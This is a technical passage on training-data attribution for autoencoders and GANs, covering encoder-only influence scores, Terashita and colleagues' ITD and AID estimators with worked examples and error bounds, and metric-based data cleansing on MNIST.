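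They applied this to four music models and found substantial shared parts in all of them. The shared influence remained even with gradient cosine, one of the attribution methods they tested, which normalizes the gradients. When they removed the 10% of training items with the highest scores at a given level and retrained, the results indicated that each level affects the outputs it is meant to describe. The split requires only a table of scores, so it would also work for VAE-TracIn, where a user could see the generally influential bright images listed separately from the images specific to one test image.

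### Influence on the latent code alone

All of these scores concern the VAE's whole loss. For users who keep only the encoder, Crabbé and van der Schaar offer two kinds of score, loss-based and representation-based example importance.

The loss-based form keeps only the encoder's part of an existing influence estimate. For TracIn, with learning rate $\eta_c$ at checkpoint $c$, the score becomes

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} \eta_c\, g_\psi^{(c)}(x_i)^\top g_\psi^{(c)}(x').$$

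Leaving out the decoder can change a training image from a proponent to an opponent. In the earlier worked example of VAE-TracIn, the decoder contributed $+1$ and the encoder $-0.2$, so the image was a proponent overall, but it is an opponent if only the encoder is counted.

The restricted score still measures a change in loss, and computing that loss requires the decoder. The score treats the decoder as fixed, whereas retraining would change both networks together. It also does not measure how far the code would move, but that distance is hard to interpret anyway, because rotating all of a plain autoencoder's codes leaves every reconstruction unchanged if the decoder undoes the rotation.

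The representation-based form uses only the codes and avoids this problem, since rotation leaves the distances between them unchanged. One version scores each training image by the inverse of its distance from the test image in latent space. Another, called SimplEx, looks for a weighted average of training codes that comes closest to the test code:

$$\min_{w}\ \Big\| f(x') - \sum_i w_i f(x_i)\Big\|, \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

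where $f$ is the encoder. Suppose the test code is $(1, 1)$ and the training codes are $(0, 0)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 4)$. SimplEx gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, because the test code is halfway between the first two. The inverse distances are 0.71, 0.71 and 0.32.

Neither version can identify opponents, because the weights are never negative. The two versions also don't estimate the effect of removing a training image, so a redundant duplicate can still get a high inverse-distance score.

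Crabbé and van der Schaar tested both forms on a denoising autoencoder for MNIST with four-dimensional codes and on an autoencoder for heartbeat recordings. For 1,000 test examples, they ranked 1,000 training examples by importance. The most important training examples shared the test example's label substantially more often than the least important ones, and representation-based methods usually did better than loss-based ones.

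This comparison disadvantages loss-based methods. They rank the strongest opponents lowest, and in Kong and Chaudhuri's VAEs, about 40% of those opponents showed the same digit as the test image. A loss-based method that correctly finds same-digit opponents would therefore score worse than one that ranks unrelated digits last.

A second experiment compared MNIST encoders trained to reconstruct images, remove noise, fill in missing pixels or classify digits. Crabbé and van der Schaar scored 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 test images by the inverse of their distance in latent space, then averaged the correlations between encoders over five runs. The three autoencoders' scores correlated at only 0.10 to 0.12 with each other and 0.06 to 0.07 with the classifier's.

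They conclude that representations learned from different training tasks are not interchangeable. The numbers are consistent with that, but the comparison lacks a baseline, which would be the correlation between two encoders trained for the same task from different starting parameters. A few very close pairs can also dominate the correlation because the scores are inverse distances. A training code at distance 0.01 scores 100 times as high as one at distance 1.

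The loss-based form has no obvious extension to contrastive learning, where the loss compares pairs of images. Harilal, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *Where Did Your Model Learn That?*, avoid this problem by using a target that involves only one image, the cosine distance between its code and the code of a slightly noisy copy. They computed self-influence on this target for three kinds of self-supervised encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Scores from independent training runs had correlations above 0.96, so the rankings depend little on the starting parameters. The researchers left the influence of one image on another image's code to future work.

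## Estimating influence in a GAN through its discriminator

In a GAN, the gradient dot product behind VAE-TracIn is exactly zero for any quantity that depends only on the generator. Write $\theta_G$ for the generator's parameters, $\theta_D$ for the discriminator's, and $r_j$ for the term that training image $x_j$ contributes to the objective, which is $\log D(x_j)$ in the original GAN. This term contains only $\theta_D$. A target function $f$ that measures generated images, such as the brightness of one pixel in $G(z)$, contains only $\theta_G$. With the generator's parameters listed first, the two gradients are

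$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \nabla_{\theta_D} r_j \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} \nabla_{\theta_G} f \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If each network had two parameters, the gradients might be $(0,0,3,-1)$ and $(2,5,0,0)$, and all four products would be zero.

Using more checkpoints does not help, because the dot product is zero at every checkpoint. The cosine and any layer-weighted version are also zero. When both networks update together, the generator's update comes entirely from the discriminator's scores for generated images. TracIn, which attributes each step's effect to the examples used in it, would therefore attribute all of the generator's movement to the random latent codes and none to the training images.

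A target that also depends on the discriminator, such as the generator's loss at a given code, gives a nonzero dot product. But that product only measures how training on $x_j$ changes the discriminator's score for a fixed generated image. The effect on the image itself still counts as zero.

### A second run with the same random draws

In 2021, Terashita and colleagues measured the indirect effect by comparing two training runs. As in Hara and colleagues' method, the second run keeps the first run's starting parameters and batches but leaves out $x_j$. It also reuses the first run's latent codes at every step, because fresh codes would themselves change both networks and could easily hide the effect of one image among tens of thousands. Every difference between the runs therefore comes from removing $x_j$.

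More complex GANs have more randomness to hold fixed during retraining. StyleGAN's generator adds random noise at several layers and sometimes mixes two latent codes in one image. When Terashita and colleagues retrained StyleGAN in their 2025 paper, they also reproduced the noise and the mixing steps.

That paper derives the method for training on the full dataset at every step, which keeps the notation simple. Both networks then follow one update rule, $\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\, v(\theta^{(t)})$, where $\theta$ holds all the parameters, $\eta$ is the learning rate and

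$$v(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \nabla_{\theta_G} V \\ -\nabla_{\theta_D} V \end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower half of $v$ has a minus sign because the discriminator increases the objective $V$ while the generator decreases it. Removing $x_j$ subtracts $r_j/N$ from $V$, which adds $\nabla r_j/N$ to the lower half and leaves the upper half unchanged.

### The joint Jacobian

Let $\Delta_t$ be the parameters of the second run minus those of the first at step $t$. Subtracting one update rule from the other gives

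$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t - \eta\big[v_{-j}(\theta_{-j}^{(t)}) - v(\theta^{(t)})\big].$$

As long as the gap is small, a linear approximation of the bracket is accurate. The difference in $v$ is then roughly the gap multiplied by the derivative of $v$, plus the missing image's own term:

$$\Delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta J_t)\,\Delta_t - \frac{\eta}{N}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \nabla_{\theta_D} r_j \end{pmatrix}.$$

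This is the recursion of Hara and colleagues for ordinary models, with the matrix $J_t$ in place of the Hessian. It is the joint Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of both networks' gradients with respect to both networks' parameters. It has four blocks:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} J_{GG} & J_{GD} \\ J_{DG} & J_{DD} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \nabla^2_{GG}V & \nabla^2_{GD}V \\ -\nabla^2_{DG}V & -\nabla^2_{DD}V \end{pmatrix}.$$

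Written separately for the two networks, the recursion becomes

$$\begin{aligned}\Delta^G_{t+1} &\approx (I-\eta J_{GG})\,\Delta^G_t - \eta J_{GD}\,\Delta^D_t,\\ \Delta^D_{t+1} &\approx (I-\eta J_{DD})\,\Delta^D_t - \eta J_{DG}\,\Delta^G_t - \tfrac{\eta}{N}\nabla r_j.\end{aligned}$$

Only the second line has a term for the missing image. At the next step, $J_{GD}$ carries the discriminator's gap to the generator, because it describes how the generator's gradient changes when the discriminator changes. $J_{DG}$ carries the generator's gap back to the discriminator.

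The signs here match those in the 2025 paper. The 2021 paper has a plus sign in front of $J_{GD}$ in the generator's line, which contradicts the recursion that line comes from. The mistake appears only in that equation, and the paper's algorithm is correct.

A GAN with two parameters shows the whole mechanism. The generator outputs the number $p$ whatever the latent code, and the discriminator scores a number $x$ as $qx$. The objective is

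$$V = q\bar{x} - qp - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the training data and the last term keeps $q$ from growing without limit. This is a small version of the Wasserstein GAN, which uses the discriminator's scores directly and not their logarithms. The gradient is $-q$ for the generator and $\bar{x}-p-q$ for the discriminator, so training settles at $q=0$ and $p=\bar{x}$. The joint Jacobian is

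$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose there are 100 training images, each a single number, the removed one is $x_j = 5$ and the learning rate is 0.1. The missing term is $-0.1 \times 5/100 = -0.005$, and the recursion is

$$\Delta p_{t+1} = \Delta p_t + 0.1\,\Delta q_t, \qquad \Delta q_{t+1} = 0.9\,\Delta q_t - 0.1\,\Delta p_t - 0.005.$$

| Step | Shift in the discriminator, $\Delta q$ | Shift in the generator, $\Delta p$ |
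|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0050 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.0095 | −0.0005 |
| 3 | −0.0135 | −0.0015 |
| 10 | −0.0284 | −0.0166 |
| 20 | −0.0218 | −0.0439 |
| 35 | 0.0004 | −0.0598 |
| 100 | −0.0002 | −0.0503 |
| Limit | 0 | −0.0500 |

The discriminator moves at step one and the generator follows at step two. In the long run, the discriminator returns to where it would have been anyway, and only the generator remains shifted. If both off-diagonal blocks were zero, the generator's shift would stay at 0 and the discriminator's would tend to $-0.05$.

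Both blocks are necessary. If we keep $J_{GD}$ but drop $J_{DG}$, the discriminator never responds to the generator's shift, so its gap stays near $-0.05$ and pushes the generator down by about 0.005 at every step. After 100 steps the estimate is $-0.45$, nine times too large, and it keeps growing. With the 2021 equation's plus sign, the generator would move up by 0.0005 at step two, and the gap would eventually grow by about 6% per step.

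The generator's shift also overshoots its limit, reaching $-0.060$ around step 35. A Hessian is symmetric, so with a fixed Hessian and a small learning rate, the gap along each eigenvector decays or grows without oscillating. The GAN's joint Jacobian instead has off-diagonal blocks of opposite sign, which make the gap spiral. An image's influence on a GAN can therefore depend noticeably on when training stops.

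The recursion is exact in this example because $V$ is quadratic and $r_j$ is linear in $q$, but its result depends on how the remaining images are weighted after one is removed. Terashita and colleagues still divide by $N$, so each remaining image keeps its old weight and the real data as a whole count for slightly less. Ordinary retraining would divide by $N-1$, which would shift the mean by $(1-5)/99 = -0.040$ instead of $-0.05$ if $\bar{x}=1$.

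For an image with $x_j = 0.5$, the two conventions give opposite signs, $-0.005$ when we keep the old weights and $+0.005$ when we rescale them. To first order, rescaling subtracts the average score from every image's score and multiplies the result by $N/(N-1)$. This leaves the ranking unchanged but can reverse the sign of scores close to the average, which matters when we use the sign to decide which images to call harmful.

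### Tracing back through the training steps

As with ordinary models, the recursion can run backward for a fixed target, so that one pass covers all the training images. Terashita and colleagues call this estimator iterative differentiation, or ITD. It carries a vector $u$ with one entry for each parameter of the two networks:

1. Set $u$ to the gradient of the target $f$ at the end of training. Its discriminator half, $u_D$, is zero.
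2. Load the parameters from the last training step. For each image, add $-\frac{\eta}{N}\nabla r_j^\top u_D$ to its score.
3. Replace $u$ with $u - \eta J^\top u$.
4. Move to the previous step and repeat until the start of training.

In the example, with $p$ as the target, $u$ starts at $(1,0)$ and becomes $(1, 0.1)$ and then $(0.99, 0.19)$. Counting back from the end of training, the last three steps contribute $0$, $-0.0005$ and $-0.00095$, so the total for a three-step run is $-0.00145$, as in the table. The zero means that the final batch has no influence on the generator, because training ends before the generator can respond to what the discriminator learned from it.

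When training uses batches, the algorithm replaces $N$ with the batch size and scores only the images in each step's batch. The 2021 version also covers training that alternates between the two networks, by setting one network's learning rate to zero at every other step.

Step 3 requires only the product $J^\top u$, not the matrix $J$ itself, which for a GAN with a million parameters would have $10^{12}$ entries and take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. The product is the gradient of the single number $u^\top v(\theta)$ with $u$ held fixed. Computing it takes time and memory proportional to the number of parameters, $d$, so a backward pass over $T$ training steps takes time of order $Td$.

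Storage is the larger problem because the algorithm must reload the parameters, batch, learning rates and latent codes from every step. At 10,000 steps, the parameters of the same GAN would take up 40 gigabytes.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) offers a way around this with REPLAY, an algorithm that computes metagradients exactly while saving only a few training states. Metagradients are derivatives of a training run's outcome with respect to its settings. ITD's estimate uses one of these, the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the weight of one image, and extrapolates it linearly from full weight to zero. If training is deterministic, REPLAY can recover any state by rerunning training from an earlier saved one. It does this recursively, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With ten saved states at each level, a run of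 10,000 steps needs to store about 40 states at a time, and the algorithm runs each step about four times.

*GUILD* (2026), a method for choosing which demonstrations to collect in imitation learning, uses REPLAY to measure how each existing demonstration affects the trained policy. REPLAY should also work for a GAN, since the joint update is deterministic once the random draws are fixed. It would eliminate most of the storage ITD requires, but the error from the straight-line extrapolation would remain.

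Like the method it extends, ITD requires second derivatives but not convergence. It also requires each image to contribute a separate term to the objective. Batch normalization in the discriminator would break this requirement because it rescales the values inside the network using the whole batch, so removing one image would change the scores for the others. Terashita and colleagues used layer normalization in their convolutional GAN, DCGAN, to stabilize training, but it also processes each image separately. The network's activations are smooth sigmoid and tanh functions, which suits a method based on second derivatives.

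### Using only the final parameters

The other estimator extends Koh and Liang's influence function. Terashita and colleagues call it approximate implicit differentiation, or AID. It assumes that training has reached an equilibrium, where $v(\theta) = 0$. If the weight of $x_j$ falls slightly, the equilibrium must move so that $v$ stays at zero, and extending that movement to complete removal gives

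$$\theta_{-j} - \theta \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,J^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \nabla_{\theta_D} r_j\end{pmatrix}.$$

This formula uses the inverse of the joint Jacobian where Koh and Liang's uses the inverse Hessian. In the example, $J^{-1}$ maps $(0, -0.05)$ to $(-0.05, 0)$, which is the limit in the table.

Inverting $J$ directly is out of the question for a large network, so AID uses a series cut off after $M$ terms:

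$$J^{-1} \approx \eta\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}(I-\eta J)^m.$$

The user chooses the constant $\eta$, which need not be the learning rate. The algorithm starts with $w = \nabla f$ and replaces $w$ with $w - \eta J^\top w + \nabla f$ $M-1$ times. It then gives each training image the score $-\frac{\eta}{N}\nabla r_j^\top w_D$. Because it uses the final parameters throughout, the same $w$ works for every training image and the calculation needs no training history.

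| | ITD | AID |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters required | From every training step | From the last step |
| Time | Order $Td$ | Order $Md$ |
| Memory | Order $Td$ | Order $d$ |
| Assumption about training | No convergence needed | Convergence to a stable equilibrium, with $J$ invertible there |
| Error bound favours | Short runs | Long runs |

The times are for scoring one training image. To score all the training images, AID computes one additional gradient per image at the end, while ITD computes one for each time an image was used in training.

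AID treats the last $M$ training steps as if they all took place at the final parameters. In the two-parameter GAN the Jacobian never changes, so $M$ terms of the series with $\eta = 0.1$ give exactly the shift in the table at step $M$. If training stopped after 20 steps, the true shift would be $-0.044$. AID would give this value with $M=20$, but $-0.050$ with $M=100$, because more terms bring the estimate closer to the shift at equilibrium, which training has not yet reached.

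The choice of $\eta$ and $M$ also limits what AID can detect. In a direction with curvature $c$, the truncated series recovers a fraction $1-(1-\eta c)^M$ of the full inverse. Terashita and colleagues used $M = 1000$ and $\eta = 0.001$ for StyleGAN. These settings recover 63% of the inverse where the curvature is 1 and about 10% where it is 0.1. AID therefore understates shifts in flat directions, where removing an image can move the parameters farthest.

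The stability assumption is also demanding, because it requires every eigenvalue of the joint Jacobian's symmetric part, $\frac12(J+J^\top)$, to be at least $\mu > 0$ near the equilibrium. The off-diagonal blocks cancel in this sum, so each network must have suitable curvature of its own.

The two-parameter GAN fails the test even though its training converges, because its objective is linear in $p$. Adding a penalty of $0.05p^2$ would give the generator a curvature of 0.1. The condition Terashita and colleagues use to guarantee convergence, $\eta < 2\mu/\|J\|^2$, would then hold for learning rates below about 0.079. They acknowledge that GAN training does not converge locally in general, and they evaluate AID on networks that may not meet the assumption.

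### When the error grows exponentially

ITD makes two approximations at every step. It evaluates the image's gradient $\nabla r_j$ and the Jacobian $J$ at the parameters of the original run, although the second run has moved away from them. Each step of training can then stretch the errors from all earlier steps. Let $\sigma$ be the largest factor by which a single step can stretch a gap, which is the maximum of $\|I-\eta J\|$ over all parameter values. Let $a$ be the maximum length of $\nabla r_j/N$, $b$ the fastest rate at which that gradient can change as the parameters move, and $c_J$ the same for the Jacobian. If $\sigma > 1$, Terashita and colleagues prove that

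$$\text{ITD error} \;\le\; \frac{\eta^2 ab}{(\sigma-1)^2}\,T\sigma^T + \frac{\eta^3a^2c_J}{(\sigma-1)^3}\,\sigma^{2T-1}.$$

Both terms grow exponentially with the number of training steps. For $\sigma = 1.001$, the factor $\sigma^{2T-1}$ is about 7 after 1,000 steps and about 480 million after 10,000. The actual error may be far smaller than this upper limit, since few steps stretch the gap by the maximum factor and the gap rarely points in the worst direction.

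The stretching can come from the coupling between the networks or from a network's own curvature, when the generator's loss curves downward or the discriminator's objective curves upward. If neither network has curvature and the off-diagonal entries are $-1$ and $1$, $\sigma$ equals $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, which is always above 1. At a learning rate of 0.1 this is about 1.005, enough to multiply a gap by about 145 over 1,000 steps. At 0.001 the same coupling would widen the gap by only 0.5% over 10,000 steps, so curvature is the greater concern at small learning rates.

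If training starts close enough to a stable equilibrium, $\sigma$ is below 1 in that neighbourhood, and the bound levels off however long training lasts:

$$\text{ITD error} \;\le\; \frac{\eta^2 ab}{(1-\sigma)^2} + \frac{\eta^3a^2c_J}{(1-\sigma)^3}.$$

A GAN trained from random parameters is unlikely to start in such a place. Lowering the learning rate $\eta$ does not shrink this bound toward zero, contrary to a remark by Terashita and colleagues, because $1-\sigma$ shrinks in proportion to $\eta$ and the powers of $\eta$ in the numerator and denominator cancel. A larger training set does help. Both $a$ and $b$ contain a factor of $1/N$, so the bound falls as $1/N^2$ while the influence of a single image falls only as $1/N$.

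The bound for AID has four parts and applies only under the stability assumptions, where $\sigma$ is now below 1 and $\rho$ is the radius of the neighbourhood in which the assumptions hold.

| Source of error | Upper limit | Shrinks with |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off the series | $\frac{\eta a}{1-\sigma}\sigma^M$ | More terms $M$ |
| Using the final parameters in place of the equilibrium | $\left(\frac{\eta b}{1-\sigma}+\frac{\eta^2ac_J}{(1-\sigma)^2}\right)\rho\sigma^T(1-\sigma^{M-1})$ | Longer training $T$ |
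| Comparing two equilibria instead of two runs at step $T$ | $2\rho\sigma^T$ | Longer training $T$ |
| Linear approximation | $\frac{\eta^2ab}{(1-\sigma)^2}+\frac{\eta^3a^2c_J}{(1-\sigma)^3}$ | Larger training set $N$ |

The second limit rises with $M$, so a short series works better for a short run. The third limit has no factor of $1/N$, so it can exceed the influence of any single image until training is nearly complete. With $\sigma = 0.999$ and $N = 50{,}000$ images, $\sigma^T$ takes about 10,800 steps to fall below $1/N$.

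When either calculation becomes unstable, Terashita and colleagues replace $J$ with $J + \gamma I$. This corresponds to adding a penalty of $\frac12\gamma\|\theta\|^2$ to each network's loss, and it adds little computation. In one of their DCGAN experiments, they used $\gamma = 0.1$ with a learning rate of 0.001 over 10,000 steps. With these settings, the added term multiplies the effect of a batch by about 0.9999 at each later step, which reduces the effect of the earliest batches to about 37% of what it would otherwise be.

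The same setting cannot stop strong growth. In a direction where the curvature is $-2$, it lowers the stretch per step only from 1.002 to 1.0019. A larger $\gamma$ would stabilize the calculation, but it would also move the estimate further from the actual training run.

### Adaptive optimizers, averaged generators and fine-tuning

The 2021 method assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. Most current GANs use other optimizers, so the 2025 paper by Terashita and colleagues adapts ITD to RMSProp, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its usual size:

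$$\tilde v = \frac{v}{\sqrt{s}+\delta}, \qquad s \leftarrow \alpha s + (1-\alpha)v^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how slowly the running average $s$ changes, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two discriminator parameters have typical gradients of 0.01 and 1, and the removed image contributed 0.001 to each. With a learning rate of 0.002, removing the image would change both parameters by 0.000002 in one step of plain gradient descent. Under RMSProp, it would change the first by about 0.0002 and the second by about 0.000002, so a recursion that ignored the optimizer would get the relative sizes of these changes wrong by a factor of 100. The adapted recursion has the same form as before but takes its derivatives from $\tilde v$ instead of $v$.

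Because $s$ depends on past gradients, removing an image changes $s$, and therefore the size of later steps, even when the image is not in the batch. Tracking this effect would require another recursion alongside the main one. Terashita and colleagues leave it out and say that the estimates remain accurate enough in practice. However, they used this shortcut on StyleGAN, where they did not compare estimated with true influence because retraining would have taken too much computation, so the support for the shortcut is indirect.

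Work on language models also suggests that the optimizer matters. *OptiSelect* (2026) reports that LESS, which extends TracIn to account for Adam's rescaling of gradients, consistently selects better training data for models trained with Adam than a version that assumes plain gradient descent. That correction alone would not make TracIn work for GANs, because rescaling each parameter separately still leaves the training image's gradient at zero wherever the generator's gradient is nonzero.

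StyleGAN also keeps a smoothed copy of its generator, which it uses to produce the final images. After each step, the copy moves a small fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the current generator. Its gap follows the same rule:

$$\bar\Delta_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,\bar\Delta_t + \beta\,\Delta^G_{t+1}.$$

The final averaged copy depends on the generator at every past step, so the backward pass must add a share of the target's gradient at each step. For the generator $k$ steps before the end, that share is $\beta(1-\beta)^k\nabla f$. The paper's appendix swaps the two networks' blocks in its averaging matrix, which would smooth the discriminator instead of the generator. The formulas here follow from the update rule, not from that matrix.

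Averaging the generator delays the effect of removing an image. Terashita and colleagues used $\beta = 0.001$ and batches of 8 from 3,336 cat photographs, which makes 417 steps per epoch, or pass through the data. If removing an image shifted the generator by a constant amount throughout the last epoch and not at all before it, the averaged generator would show about 34% of that shift. For AID, they paired the averaged generator with the final discriminator, although the two were never paired during training.

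Even with these adjustments, ITD would have to store every parameter of a large GAN thousands of times. Terashita and colleagues reduced the storage needed with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix. They used matrices of rank 16, so for a 512-by-512 layer, ITD stores 16,384 values instead of 262,144, a 16-fold reduction.

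In one experiment, a StyleGAN trained on photographs of human faces was fine-tuned on cat photographs for 50 epochs, using LoRA matrices added to both the generator and the discriminator. The joint Jacobian then covers only the LoRA parameters, and its off-diagonal blocks link the generator's parameters to the discriminator's. The storage saving is still modest, since storing a million LoRA parameters at each of almost 21,000 steps would take 83 gigabytes. The scores also cover only the cat photographs. Any influence of the human faces is already in the fixed weights, and measuring it would require the history of the original training run.

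## Finding training images that harm a GAN's output quality

The estimators in the previous section can score training images against any differentiable quantity that depends on a GAN's parameters, but the GAN's own loss is a poor choice because a generator that produces worse images can have a better loss. Suppose the generator is trained to minimize $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. If a weak discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image, a generator that produces only noise has a loss of $-0.69$. A much better generator, trained against a stronger discriminator that gives its convincing images a score of only 0.1, would have a higher loss of $-0.11$.

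In 2021, Terashita and colleagues proposed using evaluation metrics instead, so that a harmful image is one whose removal should improve the chosen metric.

### Three metrics and one score per image

The average log-likelihood is the simplest of the three metrics Terashita and colleagues used. To compute it, they fit a kernel density estimate to the generated points and average the log-density of held-out real data under that estimate. Higher values are better. The metric suits data with few dimensions, so they used it only for one- and two-dimensional examples.

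The inception score needs a trained classifier. Let $p_c(y|\tilde x_m)$ be the class probabilities it gives to the generated image $\tilde x_m$, and $p_c(y)$ the average of these over all $M$ generated images. Then

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_c(y|\tilde x_m)\,\|\,p_c(y)\big)\Big).$$

If the classifier is certain about every image, the score depends only on how evenly the classes occur. Ten equally common digits give a score of 10, and a generator that produces only one digit scores 1. If 28% of the images are 1s and each other digit makes up 8%, the score is 8.8. The score doesn't use real images directly, so it can't detect a generator that produces the same perfect image of each digit every time.

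The Fréchet inception distance (FID) does compare generated images with real ones. A classifier turns each image into a feature vector, and the metric fits one Gaussian to the real vectors, with mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and another to the generated ones:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means for real and generated images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. For example, means of 0 and 0.5 with standard deviations of 1 and 0.8 give $0.25+0.04=0.29$. The standard version uses 2,048 features from Inception, a network trained on photographs. For MNIST, Terashita and colleagues used 128 features from a small digit classifier they trained, so their MNIST values are not comparable with FIDs published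 elsewhere.

All three metrics are differentiable with respect to the generated images. For a metric $E$, the chain rule carries the gradient from the pixels to the generator's parameters:

$$\nabla_{\theta_G}E = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(\frac{\partial G(z_m)}{\partial\theta_G}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\tilde x_m}E, \qquad \Delta E_{-j} \approx (\nabla_{\theta_G}E)^\top\Delta^G.$$

Here $\Delta^G$ is the generator's estimated shift when image $j$ is missing, and $\Delta E_{-j}$ is the resulting change in the metric. The metric's gradient is the starting vector for either iterative differentiation (ITD), which traces influence back through the training steps, or approximate implicit differentiation (AID), which uses only the final parameters. With either method, one backward calculation scores every training image. A harmful image has a positive score if the metric is the inception score or the average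 log-likelihood, and a negative score if the metric is FID.

In the two-parameter GAN of the previous section, the generator always outputs $p$, and removing an image with the value 5 from 100 training images eventually shifts $p$ by $-0.05$. Suppose $p=1$ and the held-out data have a mean of 0.9. The mean term of the FID, computed on the raw numbers, is $(1-0.9)^2=0.01$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is 0.2. Removing the image is therefore predicted to change this term by $0.2\times(-0.05)=-0.01$, so the image is harmful. The true change is $-0.0075$.

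Adding up the scores for a group of images can badly misestimate the effect of removing them. Removing two such images would bring $p$ to 0.9 and the mean term to zero, but removing four would bring $p$ to 0.8 and the term back to 0.01. The four images' scores add up to a predicted fall of 0.04, but the term starts at 0.01 and can't be negative.

### How well the scores match retraining

In their 2021 experiments, Terashita and colleagues trained a small fully connected GAN on points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and a convolutional GAN (DCGAN) on MNIST, each on 10,000 examples for 50 epochs. For each of ten random seeds, they picked 200 training examples, estimated each one's influence on the metrics with ITD, and then measured that influence by retraining without the example. They varied how far back the estimate and the retraining went, from the last epoch to all 50.

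Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, measured how well the two rankings agreed. The Jaccard index, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union, measured agreement between the sets formed by the ten most positive and ten most negative examples. Agreement was significantly above chance for all three metrics, except for the Jaccard index of the inception score over all 50 epochs. Agreement fell as the estimate traced back more epochs.

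The 2025 paper varied the total length of training instead, and measured the influence of 100 examples per run. Its simplest GAN has four parameters and learns a one-dimensional Gaussian. On this GAN, ITD had an average tau of 1.00 at every length from 2 to 10,000 steps. AID with 10,000 terms also reached 1.00 for runs of 10,000 steps, but only 0.25 for runs of 50. With 10 terms, it was almost perfect up to 20 steps and fell to 0.18 at 10,000. This matches the error bounds, which favour a short series for short runs and a long one for long runs.

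Results for a DCGAN on MNIST, with influence on the inception score, were much weaker. Terashita and colleagues report these averages over the eight runs out of ten that converged:

| Training steps | ITD, average tau | ITD, 10th to 90th percentile | AID with 1,000 terms, average tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.09 |
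| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.10 to 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.29 | −0.16 to 0.70 | −0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | −0.08 to 0.33 | −0.04 |

A tau of 0.94 means that 97% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.14 means 57%. The excellent agreement at 100 steps has little practical value, because by then the GAN has trained on each of its 10,000 images only once and has barely begun to learn. The paper describes ITD as significantly better than a random ranking at every training length except 1,000 steps. That exception is puzzling, since the average there is twice as high as at 2,000 steps. AID was better than random only up to 500 steps.

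The decline is consistent with Deng and colleagues' finding that error grew over longer runs for classifiers. When very few steps remained, their estimates ranked the images within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate they tried.

### Data cleansing on MNIST

A weak ranking can still be useful for data cleansing, because errors in individual scores partly cancel when thousands of images are removed together. In the 2025 experiment, Terashita and colleagues trained a larger DCGAN on 50,000 MNIST images for 10,000 steps (20 epochs). They scored every image, removed those with the most harmful scores and retrained the GAN, either from the start or only for the last epoch. They computed the scores on one set of held-out images and evaluated the retrained GANs on another, with new latent codes.

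The baselines were random removal, influence on the discriminator's loss, and Isolation Forest, an outlier detector that flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest of the data. The table shows the average changes after removing 30% of the images, over the 17 of 20 runs that converged. A negative change in FID and a positive change in inception score are improvements.

| How they chose the images | FID, full retraining | IS, full retraining | FID, last epoch only | IS, last epoch only |
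|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on FID, ITD | −0.40 | +0.09 | −0.37 | +0.04 |
| Influence on IS, ITD | −0.36 | +0.08 | −0.36 | +0.10 |
| Influence on FID, AID | +2.48 | −0.66 | +0.11 | −0.07 |
| Influence on IS, AID | +2.82 | −0.79 | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| Influence on discriminator loss, ITD | −0.33 | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| Influence on discriminator loss, AID | +1.25 | −0.45 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| Isolation Forest | +1.44 | −0.20 | +0.37 | −0.04 |
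| Random | −0.20 | +0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

ITD did best in every column, but the gains are small. With ten digits, the inception score runs from 1 to 10, so an increase of 0.1 is about 1% of its range. Results also varied a lot between runs. The FID change averaged $-0.40$ with a standard deviation of 0.50, so the standard error of that average is about 0.12.

Removing the images AID selected seriously harmed the GAN's output under full retraining. AID evaluates every image at the final parameters, so it doesn't capture how removing thousands of images would affect early training. It did better when retraining covered only the last epoch and few images were removed. Removing the 10% it selected lowered FID by 0.16.

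The two versions of ITD performed almost equally well, so tracing back only one epoch is more practical. It needs the stored parameters of 500 steps instead of 10,000, and retraining takes a twentieth of the time. Similarly, when Deng and colleagues selected training examples for classifiers and a small language model, scoring examples by their predicted effect a few steps ahead worked as well as or better than tracing their effect to the end of training. For one MNIST classifier, the best look-ahead was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

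Removing too many images lowers output quality. Removing the 90% of images that ITD selected and fully retraining raised FID by 12.69, compared with 5.39 when the images were chosen at random. The scores are linear estimates of the effect of removing a single image, so they don't reliably predict the effect of removing 90% of the dataset.

### The awkward baselines

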